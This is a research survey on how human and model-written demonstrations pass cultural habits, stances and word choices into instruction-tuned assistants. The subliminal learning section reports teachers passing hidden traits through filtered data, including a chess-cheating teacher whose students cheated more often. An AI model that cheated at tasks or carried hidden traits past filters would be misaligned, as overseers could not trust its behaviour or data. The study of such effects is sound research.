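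In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) compared countries instead of groups within one country. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries across eight regions. Each person rated how offensive 40 English social media comments were, and each comment was rated by at least three people from every region. One of the comments that divided the regions most was a question about whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Raters in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions generally found it offensive, while those in Western Europe, Oceania, Sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China did not.

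Davani and colleagues tested whether people in a region share a distinct view by dividing their agreement with one another by their agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that people agree more within their region than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, but 1.00 for the region around China. When they instead grouped people by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values, one group had a ratio of 1.46, higher than any region's. Another group, whose members agreed least with the questionnaire's moral statements, had a ratio of 0.75, meaning that they agreed more with outsiders than with one another.

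Agreement among raters was low within every region, between 0.09 and 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is partly because Davani and colleagues deliberately chose many comments that divide opinion. Still, a person's region was a poor guide to how they would rate a given comment.

PRISM, the source of the contested questions in several experiments on variety and stances, has participants from 75 countries. They held their own conversations with language models and rated the replies, which is closer to how people use an assistant than rating comments from the web. But because participants chose what to talk about, a difference between two countries' ratings may reflect different questions as well as different standards. POPQUORN and D3CODE avoid this problem by having people from different groups rate the same texts.

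### Do shared instructions remove the differences?

Demonstrators follow guidelines, which may remove many of the differences between their responses. Davani and colleagues could have tested this in D3CODE, where they gave half of the participants a definition of "extremely offensive" and let the rest use their own, but their main analyses do not compare the two groups.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's responses to prompts about gender. Everyone received definitions of toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, and rated five responses for each quality. In 85.3% of cases, people who rated the same response for the same quality gave it different scores.

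Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These percentages are probably differences in odds rather than points on the scale, because the statistical model works with odds. If a woman has an even chance of giving a response a high toxicity rating, 18% lower odds would give a man a chance of about 45%. The comparison closest to what most people would call culture is between Americans and Germans. The main results report no difference between them, even though the model included country.

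Group differences can therefore persist even when everyone is given the same definition. But OpenAI screened and supervised InstructGPT's contractors much more strictly, which might have removed differences that a one-sentence definition did not.

Applying the same rule to everyone can still exclude more answers from some groups than from others. Participants in D3CODE could say that they did not understand a comment, and Davani and colleagues left these answers out of their later analyses. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this option about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China. Americans and Australians probably didn't understand English comments less well, so they may just have been more willing to admit confusion. Similarly, some of InstructGPT's contractors may have skipped unclear prompts where others guessed.

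The closest thing to demonstrations in these datasets is a POPQUORN task in which 257 people rewrote work emails to sound more polite. The 2,346 rewritten emails had 26% more words than the originals and were considerably more formal. Other participants rated the rewrites 3.6 for politeness on average, compared with 2.8 for the originals. Although the writers all had the same instruction, they used many methods besides adding "please", such as thanking the reader or choosing more positive words.

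Pei and Jurgens say that background was associated with people's work on all four tasks, but they don't compare groups in their account of the rewriting. The emails and details about the people who wrote them are public, so someone could check whether, for example, older and younger writers used different methods under the same instruction.

### Individuals and groups

Models can learn the habits of particular people without necessarily learning those of groups. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) merged five datasets, including POPQUORN's ratings of offensiveness and politeness, into 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans. They then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model to predict how a particular person had rated a particular text. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographic details (age, gender, race and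 education), an identification number, or both.

On new texts rated by people from the training data, the personal characteristics improved the predictions. The identification number improved them much more, and adding the characteristics to the number did not substantially improve them further. For people who were not in the training data, the characteristics made almost no difference.

Orlikowski and colleagues found out why by separating raters with unusual combinations of characteristics from those with common ones. If only one rater is an Asian woman in her early sixties with a graduate degree, the model can use that description to identify her and learn how she rates, which it can't do when dozens of raters share a description. The characteristics helped mainly with raters whose description was unique, and brought no consistent gain for raters with a common one.

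This may seem to contradict the group differences in POPQUORN, which supplied some of the same ratings. But a real difference between averages can be almost useless for predicting one person's rating. Black participants rated comments as more offensive than White participants did by about 0.29 points. Suppose that the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point and that the groups are equally large. Knowing a person's group then explains only

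(0.29/2)² / ((0.29/2)² + 1²) ≈ 2%

of the variation in ratings. With a thousand ratings from each group, however, the difference between the averages would be more than six times its standard error. A model trained on thousands of responses from one group could therefore still pick up a small average tendency, even though the group label is no help in predicting what any one member will do.

Orlikowski and colleagues cite Fleisig and colleagues (2023), who found that raters' characteristics did improve predictions and identification numbers did not, so the pattern may depend on the dataset. The raters in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment all lived in the United States, so it could not test differences between countries. Their model also predicted ratings and did not write replies.

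The finding is still a useful warning for demonstration data. If a model learned its manner in Zulu from Aya's only Zulu contributor, a user could easily mistake that person's habits for a feature of Zulu culture. Even InstructGPT's team was small enough that a few prolific writers could have influenced the model's style more than any national tradition did.

### A separate model for each group

Ali and colleagues come closest to testing the later steps. They made separate training sets from the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They then used DPO to train a separate version of each of seven models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on each set.

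Models trained on liberals' ratings improved on emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points more than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings improved on the same measure by 4.7 points more than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings improved on toxicity by 3.4 points more than those trained on men's.

The backgrounds of the people giving feedback can therefore affect a model's behaviour. It is less clear what the models learned. Calling one model more emotionally aware assumes a standard of emotional awareness, and the groups disagreed about that standard. Conservatives and Black participants had given higher ratings for emotional awareness, perhaps because they rated more generously and not because they wanted a different kind of reply. Adding one point to every rating doesn't change the order of the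 responses. However, if most of a group's ratings are near the top of the scale, the model may learn less clearly which responses to avoid.

Members of the same group also often disagreed, so "the conservative model" learned from conflicting judgements. Agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, where 1 is perfect agreement.

How the researchers collected and combined the ratings also mattered. Toxicity fell about 53% more when they kept every rating than when they used only the majority rating for each response, and about 22% more with a five-point scale than with a yes-or-no choice. Ali and colleagues conclude that such technical choices have stronger effects than the raters' backgrounds. The figures do not quite support that ranking, because the effects of technical choices are given as relative changes and the group differences in percentage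 points. But the result suggests that a developer who recruits a diverse team could lose much of the benefit by taking a majority vote.

Participants in this preference-tuning experiment judged responses that a model had written, so they could only reward or punish styles the model already produced. A demonstrator can introduce a style the model would rarely have produced, so background could matter more for demonstrations than for ratings. It could also matter less, if writers' guidelines are stricter than the definitions given to raters.

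### What the base model already favours

A tuned model may resemble a certain group because its base model already did. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models, including 11 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The models rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the five options with the ratings of different groups of Americans, using a similarity score from survey research by Santurkar and colleagues in which 1 is a perfect match.

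When models weren't told whom to imitate, all of them were most similar to college-educated raters, and almost all were more similar to White raters than to Black or Asian ones. The average gap between similarity to White raters and similarity to Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. Similarity to men and to women hardly differed.

The base models already leaned towards White raters, and the lean was smaller after tuning. If demonstrators had caused it, it should have appeared or grown during tuning. The most likely source is the pretraining text.

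The size of the reduction is doubtful, though, because the datasets contain fewer ratings by Black people. Base models spread their probability fairly evenly over the options, and an even spread is closer to the distribution of many ratings than to a single rating. Suppose a model gives each of the five options a probability of 20%, and two groups both choose the options in the proportions 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%. The model scores 0.75 when compared with the full set of proportions, but an average of 0.60 when compared with one rater at a time. A group with fewer raters per text would therefore seem further from the model even if its opinions were the same. When Occhipinti and colleagues evened out the number of raters, the gaps shrank, but most base models still matched White raters best.

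Age was the only characteristic for which tuning appeared to change which raters the model matched most closely. Base models generally came closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned models came closest to the youngest. Young demonstrators could explain this shift, since the contributors to InstructGPT, OpenAssistant and Aya were mostly young. But later training or demonstrations written by other models could also explain it, and the age pattern varied between tasks, so the influence of young demonstrators is only a possibility worth investigating.

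Occhipinti and colleagues then told the models to judge a text as a member of a particular group would. They measured how far this moved the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the shift with the group's real difference from the average of all raters.

| Task | Group named in the prompt | Real difference | Shift in base models | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
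| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Politeness | Black | +0.028 | +0.022 | +0.003 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.047 | +0.029 |

When rating offensiveness, the instruction-tuned models exaggerated the real difference for Black raters and showed a difference for women that was absent from the human ratings. Telling these models to answer as a Black person made their ratings less like those of Black raters than giving them no description. Descriptions moved the base models' ratings closer to those of every group on average, but part of this improvement was unrelated to the group described. The base models had initially rated the comments as too offensive, and most descriptions lowered their ratings.

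Tuning had evidently taught the models something about groups, but what they learned looks more like a stereotype than a group's own point of view. Demonstrators could produce this effect without belonging to those groups, for example by writing especially careful replies whenever a request mentioned women or Black people. The comparison cannot show whether they did, because it covers everything done to turn the base model into the finished one.

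### The case of "delve"

The best-known claim that contractors' backgrounds show in a model concerns the word "delve", which became much more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, credit Hern (2024) with the hypothesis that the model picked up such words from the people who provide feedback for training, because the words are more common in their varieties of English, such as Nigerian English.

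Juzek and Ward first searched 26.7 million abstracts from the medical database PubMed for words whose use rose sharply between 2020 and 2024 with no obvious cause, which excluded words like "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 rewrite about 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and kept the words it used significantly more often than the human authors had. This left 21 words to explain, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore".

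To test the hypothesis about dialect, they looked up these words in the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different varieties of English. They found no evidence that the words were especially common in any collection. This counts against the hypothesis, but not decisively, because most of the collections contain only about a million words. A word with a frequency of five per million would appear about five times in such a collection, though chance could make that one or nine. If speakers of one dialect used the word twice as often, the difference would be hard to detect, but a tenfold difference would stand out.

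Juzek and Ward also checked when the preference for this kind of text arises in training. OpenAI does not release the base model behind ChatGPT, so they used Llama 2 and measured the per-word uncertainty of its base and chat versions on abstracts. The base model was about equally uncertain about human abstracts (1.616) and ChatGPT's (1.633), while the chat version was clearly less uncertain about ChatGPT's (0.886) than about human ones (1.051). Some step after pretraining had therefore made this style more predictable to the model. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that the difference may come from features of the text other than the 21 words, and the comparison does not separate the effect of demonstrations from that of preference tuning.

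Finally, they asked people recruited online to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with the words and one without. The results were inconclusive, in part because participants seemed wary of abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. A later study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), found that human evaluators favoured texts with overused words, which supports the idea that feedback encourages them. It is still unclear whether this preference depends on who the evaluators are or on the task. People from any background may prefer the abstract that sounds more learned when they have to choose quickly.

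The hypothesis also does not distinguish two ways contractors could spread a word. Demonstrators put their own vocabulary into the data, while raters choose among words a model has already produced and may reward one they would never use themselves. Even if feedback made "delve" common, that would not show that the raters use it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the demonstrations behind ChatGPT for the word, so the hypothesis still lacks its most direct test.

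### Separating the causes

An assistant's outlook is hard to trace to its demonstrators because many other influences can encourage the same outlook. Suppose an assistant advises a user to put personal fulfilment ahead of their parents' wishes. English-language web text may contain a lot of such advice. The request was in English, which makes an English or American context more likely. The guidelines may tell writers to respect the user's independence, and a young graduate writing the demonstration may sincerely agree. Any of these four influences could be responsible for the advice, and removing one might not change it.

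Published comparisons do not isolate the effect of demonstrators' cultural background. Studies of finished assistants measure the combined effect of pretraining, guidelines, demonstrators and later training. Comparing a base model with its tuned version removes only the effect of pretraining. The people behind the other three influences also resemble one another, because companies choose contractors who agree with their researchers.

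An experiment could separate the causes by varying them one at a time. Researchers might recruit two teams of writers in each of four countries, with perhaps 50 people of similar age and education in each team. Every team would answer the same 2,000 requests in English, 1,000 with no instruction except to be helpful and 1,000 under a detailed guideline. LIMA's results suggest that 1,000 demonstrations are enough to set a model's manner, so researchers could train a separate model on each set of 1,000, starting from the same base. The experiment would produce 16,000 responses, about as many as Dolly contains.

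Having two teams in each country would show whether a difference belongs to the country or only to the people who happened to take part. For any trait, such as how often a reply mentions family, researchers could calculate

E = D(different countries) − D(same country)

where D is the average difference between two models on requests that neither had seen in training. The first term covers pairs of models whose writers came from different countries, and the second covers pairs whose writers came from separate teams in one country. If E is close to zero, the models have picked up the habits of individuals. If it is clearly above zero, they have picked up something that writers in a country share.

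The researchers could calculate E for the demonstrations, then for the tuned models, and again after giving every model the same preference tuning. A difference that is large in the demonstrations but absent from the models would mean that training did not transfer it. Comparing E with and without the guideline would show how much variation the guideline removes. The researchers could measure the influence of language by having bilingual writers also answer some of the requests in their first language. Repeating the training with a second base model, pretrained on a different mix of text, would show whether pretraining can outweigh the demonstrations.

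## What changes when models write the demonstrations?

The contractors, employees and volunteers described so far wrote their own responses, but models write most of the responses in recent openly documented data. Developers call the model that writes the responses the teacher and the model trained on them the student. A student can pick up habits from people its developer never hired, because those people helped train the teacher.

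### How models came to write the data

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own instruction-tuning data. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one instruction and one example. They then repeated four steps.

1. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, usually six by people and two by the model itself, and let it continue with new ones.
2. They asked GPT-3 whether each new task was a classification task, meaning one with only a few possible answers.
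3. GPT-3 wrote an input and a response for each task. For classification tasks it started from the answer, because otherwise its inputs tended to share one answer. For example, when the task was to find grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct sentences.
4. Software discarded faulty examples and instructions that were too similar to existing ones.

The similarity measure, ROUGE-L, compares two texts of m and n words. If the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order has l words, a common form of the score is

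R = 2l / (m + n)

A new instruction was added to the pool only if its similarity score against every existing instruction was below 0.7. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the moon" share five words in order, so they score 10/13, or 0.77, and the filter would reject whichever came later. "Compose verses on the ocean" asks for much the same thing as the first but would pass, because the two score only 0.18.

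Software also discarded examples that had the same input but different outputs. This removes contradictions, but also cases where both answers are good, so the student isn't trained on that variation.

The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the responses were acceptable. Training on this data still raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, close to the 40.8 scored by an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations. Wang and colleagues note that many of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct, which fits the view that demonstrations mostly select a way of responding.

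GPT-3 was a base model, so the only demonstrators behind this data were the people who wrote the 175 tasks. This changed in 2023 with Stanford University's Alpaca. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), Alpaca combined the Self-Instruct method with outputs from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained with human feedback. Models trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples therefore learned to imitate an existing assistant.

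WildChat has human prompts but model-written responses. Bhatia and colleagues think its many neutral answers come from GPT-3.5, which tended to refuse contested questions.

### What Olmo 3 learned from

*Olmo 3* lists the sources of every group of demonstrations for its 7-billion-parameter models. The table combines them by subject.

| Subject | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 956,835 (42%) | 373,762 (17%) |
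| Programming | 669,354 (30%) | 328,614 (15%) |
| Conversation and precise instructions | 448,769 (20%) | 446,371 (21%) |
| Safety | 89,642 (4%) | 110,295 (5%) |
| Multilingual (Aya) | 98,597 (4%) | 99,987 (5%) |
| Tool use, puzzles and other tasks | 5,271 (0.2%) | 793,083 (37%) |
| Total | 2,268,468 | 2,152,112 |

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote about 78% of the Think set's examples, counting every group for which the developers name it as the teacher. DeepSeek-R1, the other main teacher, wrote about 12%. Many of the mathematics problems appear up to 16 times, each time with a different solution. The student model therefore sees several responses to one prompt, which human-written datasets seldom offer, but they all come from the same teacher.

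Models also did much of the work besides writing responses. For one large group of programming examples, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions per problem, and the developers kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. For 200,000 examples of tool use, OpenAI models wrote whole conversations, including the simulated user's request and the simulated tool's output.

Very little human writing remains in the responses. The Think set includes prompts from OpenAssistant and Aya, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote new responses to them. Only the set's 290 examples about the model's own identity might contain human responses. The Instruct set includes 7,132 examples from OpenAssistant, 99,987 from Aya and 89,981 from FLAN. If the developers kept the original responses, those responses make up about 9% of the set. Nearly half of them come from FLAN's research tasks and were not written as an assistant's replies.

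In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) started with human-written web pages and had a model write an instruction that each page could answer. The model then selected the best pairs for training, so the responses kept their human authors' wording, but the model chose whose writing to include. On the Alpaca leaderboard, their LLaMA model after two rounds outperformed every other LLaMA-based model that had not been trained on a stronger model's outputs.

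### Style, ability and reasoning

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that early, cheaply trained imitations of ChatGPT learned its confident, well-organised style better than its accuracy. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT imitation data. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, often missing the difference in accuracy. On standard tests, however, the students closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the data covered heavily.

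Demonstrations that include a teacher's reasoning can teach more than this, because they give the student intermediate steps to imitate as well as an answer. After instruction tuning alone, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think solved 69.6% of problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The Instruct version, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, solved 6.7% at the same point in training.

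This is consistent with the earlier finding. Gudibande and colleagues made an exception for tasks with plenty of imitation data, and mathematics is the largest subject in the Think set. Olmo 3's developers also included reasoning traces late in pretraining, so instruction tuning did not have to teach reasoning from scratch.

Factual knowledge still seems to depend more on the base model. The 32-billion-parameter Think model trained on almost the same demonstrations as the smaller one. After this stage, it led by only 1.2 points on MATH, a test of competition problems, and by 3.9 on the 2024 AIME, but it led by 12.3 points on PopQA, a test of factual recall (33.1% against 20.8%). The pattern is not fully consistent, since the larger model also led by 8.6 points on the 2025 AIME.

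Imitation eventually stopped helping the Think model, whose performance fell when the developers trained it further on reasoning by Qwen3 32B. They then built preference pairs, with the same teacher's responses as the preferred ones and a much weaker Qwen3 model's responses as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the smaller Think model's score on the 2025 AIME from 57.6% to 62.7%, but lowered its MATH score by two points.

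### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait that its demonstrations never mention. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. Software removed every response that contained anything but numbers. After training on the remaining lists, a student that started from the same model named owls as its favourite animal more often. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models.

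A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why a shared starting point matters. Write θ for the parameters both models start from, and suppose that the teacher's trait comes from a small change d, so its parameters are θ + d. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs for some input change with the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training reduces the squared difference, its first step moves the student's parameters by a positive multiple of

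s = JᵀJd

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · s = dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whether the input concerns owls or numbers. But the step may point only slightly towards that change, so the result does not guarantee that the trait will appear. If the student had started from different parameters than the teacher, most of the difference between their outputs would have nothing to do with the trait, and the argument would fail.

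In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied what the student learns. Researchers can often give a model a trait by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. An instruction to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding such a vector, and training a student on numbers that a model wrote under that instruction shifted the student's activity in a similar direction. Undoing this shift removed more than half of the student's new behaviour. Different models represent concepts differently, which would explain why a vector from one model means little in another.

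The effect can be very fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The system message during training included a line saying that the student was ChatGPT. With the same line present after training, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its responses to questions about its favourite animal, up from 8.9% before training. When the line named Qwen instead, the rate was 0.9%.

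Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning only when they trained the model with LoRA, not when they trained all of its parameters. They concluded that it is an artefact of LoRA, a method that needs less compute and trains a small addition to each of the model's matrices. The addition's rank limits the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this. When trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student chose cats 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with a rank-1 LoRA. Penalising large parameter changes also strengthened the effect in high-rank students, as did adding more distinct examples. With far more data, even full fine-tuning transferred the preference. The researchers suggest that a constrained student cannot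 fit each list separately, so it learns a simpler change that also expresses the preference. If so, finding no effect in small experiments gives little reassurance to developers who train on millions of examples.

The shared base model is also a less strict condition than it first seemed. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small base models on number lists from teacher models that each favoured a particular animal. They compared each student with control students whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median increase in those cases.

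| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models exists but is much weaker. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

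Models can pass on skills and bad behaviour in the same way as favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions, with anything about counting or spelling removed. A student trained on these answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a second set-up. A control student that learned from the untrained model's answers scored 26.6%. In another experiment, a teacher that cheated at chess wrote lists of numbers, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, which carry more information than the text that demonstrations usually contain.

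Ordinary prose may be a more important route for passing preferences between different model families. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answered Alpaca instructions. Students from other families picked up the preference even after filters removed every answer they flagged for it. Later investigators found faint traces of the preference that people and model judges could often identify by reading the data, so the students were learning by ordinary imitation of content the filters had missed.

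### How far a guideline can travel

Alpaca shows how one team's choices could reach another team's model. OpenAI trained its models on responses and rankings that contractors produced under its guidelines. The Stanford team behind Alpaca then collected responses from one of those models, and other developers trained on those responses without access to the guidelines.

The evidence is strongest for the last step, from teacher to student, because student models clearly copy their teachers' style and often their stances. It is weaker for the step from guidelines to teacher, and OpenAI's suspicion about hedged answers is one of the few documented examples. Nobody appears to have traced a single habit from a written guideline through a teacher to a student. It is reasonable to infer that the habits of OpenAI's contractors now appear in other companies' assistants, but the size of the effect is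 unknown.

Olmo 3's developers expected their model to pick up some unwanted traits from the models that wrote its training data. They removed responses that mentioned other model developers, as well as reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. Their list of filters includes no equivalent for American political values, although GPT-4.1, an American model, wrote part of the Instruct data. Software can easily find a company's name, but habits such as opening with praise or ending with a list of suggestions are much harder to filter out.

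A habit can also grow as it passes from model to model. Suppose that 70% of a teacher's answers begin with praise, that the first token decides whether they do, and that a developer samples the demonstrations at a temperature of 0.5. The share in the data is then

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84%

If a student fits this data perfectly and becomes the next teacher, sampled in the same way, 97% of its demonstrations would begin with praise. The share grows in this invented example even though nobody wanted more praise. Real developers use various temperatures and filter the results, so the share could grow more slowly or not at all. But *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites work by Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showing that repeated training on generated data makes rare outputs progressively disappear.

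Many developers also use the same teacher models to write their demonstrations, which may be one reason assistants from different companies give such similar answers. For example, QwQ-32B wrote the solutions in OpenThoughts3, a public dataset that supplied much of Olmo 3's Think data. Any other model trained on OpenThoughts3 also learns from QwQ-32B's solutions.

### Varied prompts and varied responses

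Model-written data can still be diverse. A developer can use several teacher models. Olmo 3's second round of instruction tuning, which used more sources, restored some of the variety that the first round had removed. A developer can also ask one teacher for many kinds of text, which costs far less than hiring many kinds of writers.

The best-known method uses personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Ge, Chan and colleagues introduced Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas derived automatically from web text, in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024). A developer can ask a model for a mathematics problem that a beekeeper might need to solve, then repeat the request with a bus driver or a nurse. Tülu 3, an earlier set of models and data from the Allen Institute for AI, used this method to write prompts for mathematics, programming and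 following precise instructions. Olmo 3 reuses about 255,000 of these prompts in its Instruct data, and its Think data includes 223,123 new ones.

In the Think data, the persona affects only the request. QwQ-32B answered all of these prompts, and the developers kept the responses that met the stated requirements, such as a word limit. A beekeeper and a bus driver may ask about different things, but QwQ-32B answers both in the same manner.

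The developers compared a model trained on 100,000 reasoning examples with one that had also trained on up to 100,000 persona-based examples. The score for following checkable instructions rose from 35.7 to 70.4, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 52.4 to 64.1. The developers did not test an equal number of prompts of the same kind written without personas, so the gains may come from practice with precise instructions rather than from the personas.

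They did not measure whether personas made the responses more varied. The finished Think model offers only indirect evidence. Despite its persona-based prompts, its embedding diversity on checkable instructions was about 0.20, compared with 0.35 for the base model. Diversity might have been even lower without personas, but varied requests did not prevent the drop.

Developers could instead have the teacher write each response as a particular persona would. This would probably make the responses differ more, though not necessarily in the ways that real people differ. Occhipinti and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned models they tested stereotyped groups when rating offensive comments. A teacher that stereotypes groups would write those stereotypes into the student's demonstrations.

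## Can an assistant be trained to keep more than one kind of helpfulness?

A teacher model writing as many different personas is only one possible source of variety. Researchers have also trained models on survey answers from different countries, on many answers to the same request, and on conflicting preferences. A developer first has to decide whether more than one kind of helpfulness is worth having, because a single standard has advantages.

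### The case for one standard

A single standard makes an assistant predictable. Someone who asks the same question twice gets the same kind of answer, and a company can tell its customers what to expect. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue for more variety but accept that some forms of it may be undesirable in controlled settings such as customer support. They also see less need for variety where there is one correct objective, such as winning a two-player game.

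A single standard of helpfulness also makes equal treatment more likely. If an assistant adapts its answers based on what kind of person it infers the user is, two people with the same symptoms may get different medical advice, and neither will see what the other was told.

An assistant with one kind of helpfulness is also easier to test. An assistant with ten settings that users can switch on or off has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and testing each version with 5,000 requests would take more than five million responses. Safety tests need to find rare failures, and the altered loss functions that preserve rare answers can also preserve harmful ones.

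Varying answers at random doesn't serve users well on average. In the earlier advice example, choosing the kind of answer at random satisfied 46% of users, while always giving the most common kind satisfied 60%. To do better, an assistant has to offer several answers at once or find out which one the user wants.

### The case against it

The 60% figure also means that four in ten users never get the answer they want. Sorensen and colleagues object that preference tuning aims at an average preference and so treats disagreement between people as noise. They add that many societies see accepting competing values as good in itself.

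In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how far people's preferences differ from what models offer. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing help, and chose one of four responses to each. Three came from a hand-picked set, with one at each end of a scale of values and one in between. The fourth was the default response of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model.

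The main analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). In every country, people's average choices were spread over all four combinations of these values. The English responses of 21 models fell almost entirely into the secular, self-expressive combination, which contained only 41% of people's scores.

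The other 59% don't necessarily dislike ordinary assistants. The researchers picked responses that differed in values, and their main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the default Llama response. People who were content with the standard answer were therefore underrepresented in the result.

An assistant's habits can also show up in what people write with it. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write argumentative essays with GPT-3, with InstructGPT or with no model. Essays by different people became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. The similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed, while the users' own sentences stayed as varied. InstructGPT had gone through preference tuning as well as instruction tuning, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

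Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) compared 118 Indian and American writers in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. AI suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles and improved the Americans' efficiency more. A single standard can cause this kind of unequal treatment because the same suggestions suit one group better than the other.

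### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things people may mean when they ask for a pluralistic model. The sample answers below are invented responses to the question of whether adult children should look after their elderly parents at home.

| Kind | What the model does | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | presents the range of reasonable views | "Many people see it as a duty. Others think trained carers do it better, or that the parents' own wishes should decide." |
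| Steerable | adopts a view that the user or developer has requested, here that family duty comes first | "Yes. They cared for you, and now it is your turn. Start by asking your brothers and sisters what each of them can do." |
| Distributional | gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | "Yes" in 50 conversations out of 100, "no" in 30 and "it depends" in 20, if the population splits that way |

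The first kind takes its name from the Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Write x for the question and y for an answer. Sorensen and colleagues define the window as

W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its response covers all of W(x). A steerable model receives an attribute a, such as a value or a culture, together with the question, and its response must faithfully reflect a. A distributional model has to satisfy

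p(y | x) = g(y | x)

where g is the share of a chosen population that would give the answer y.

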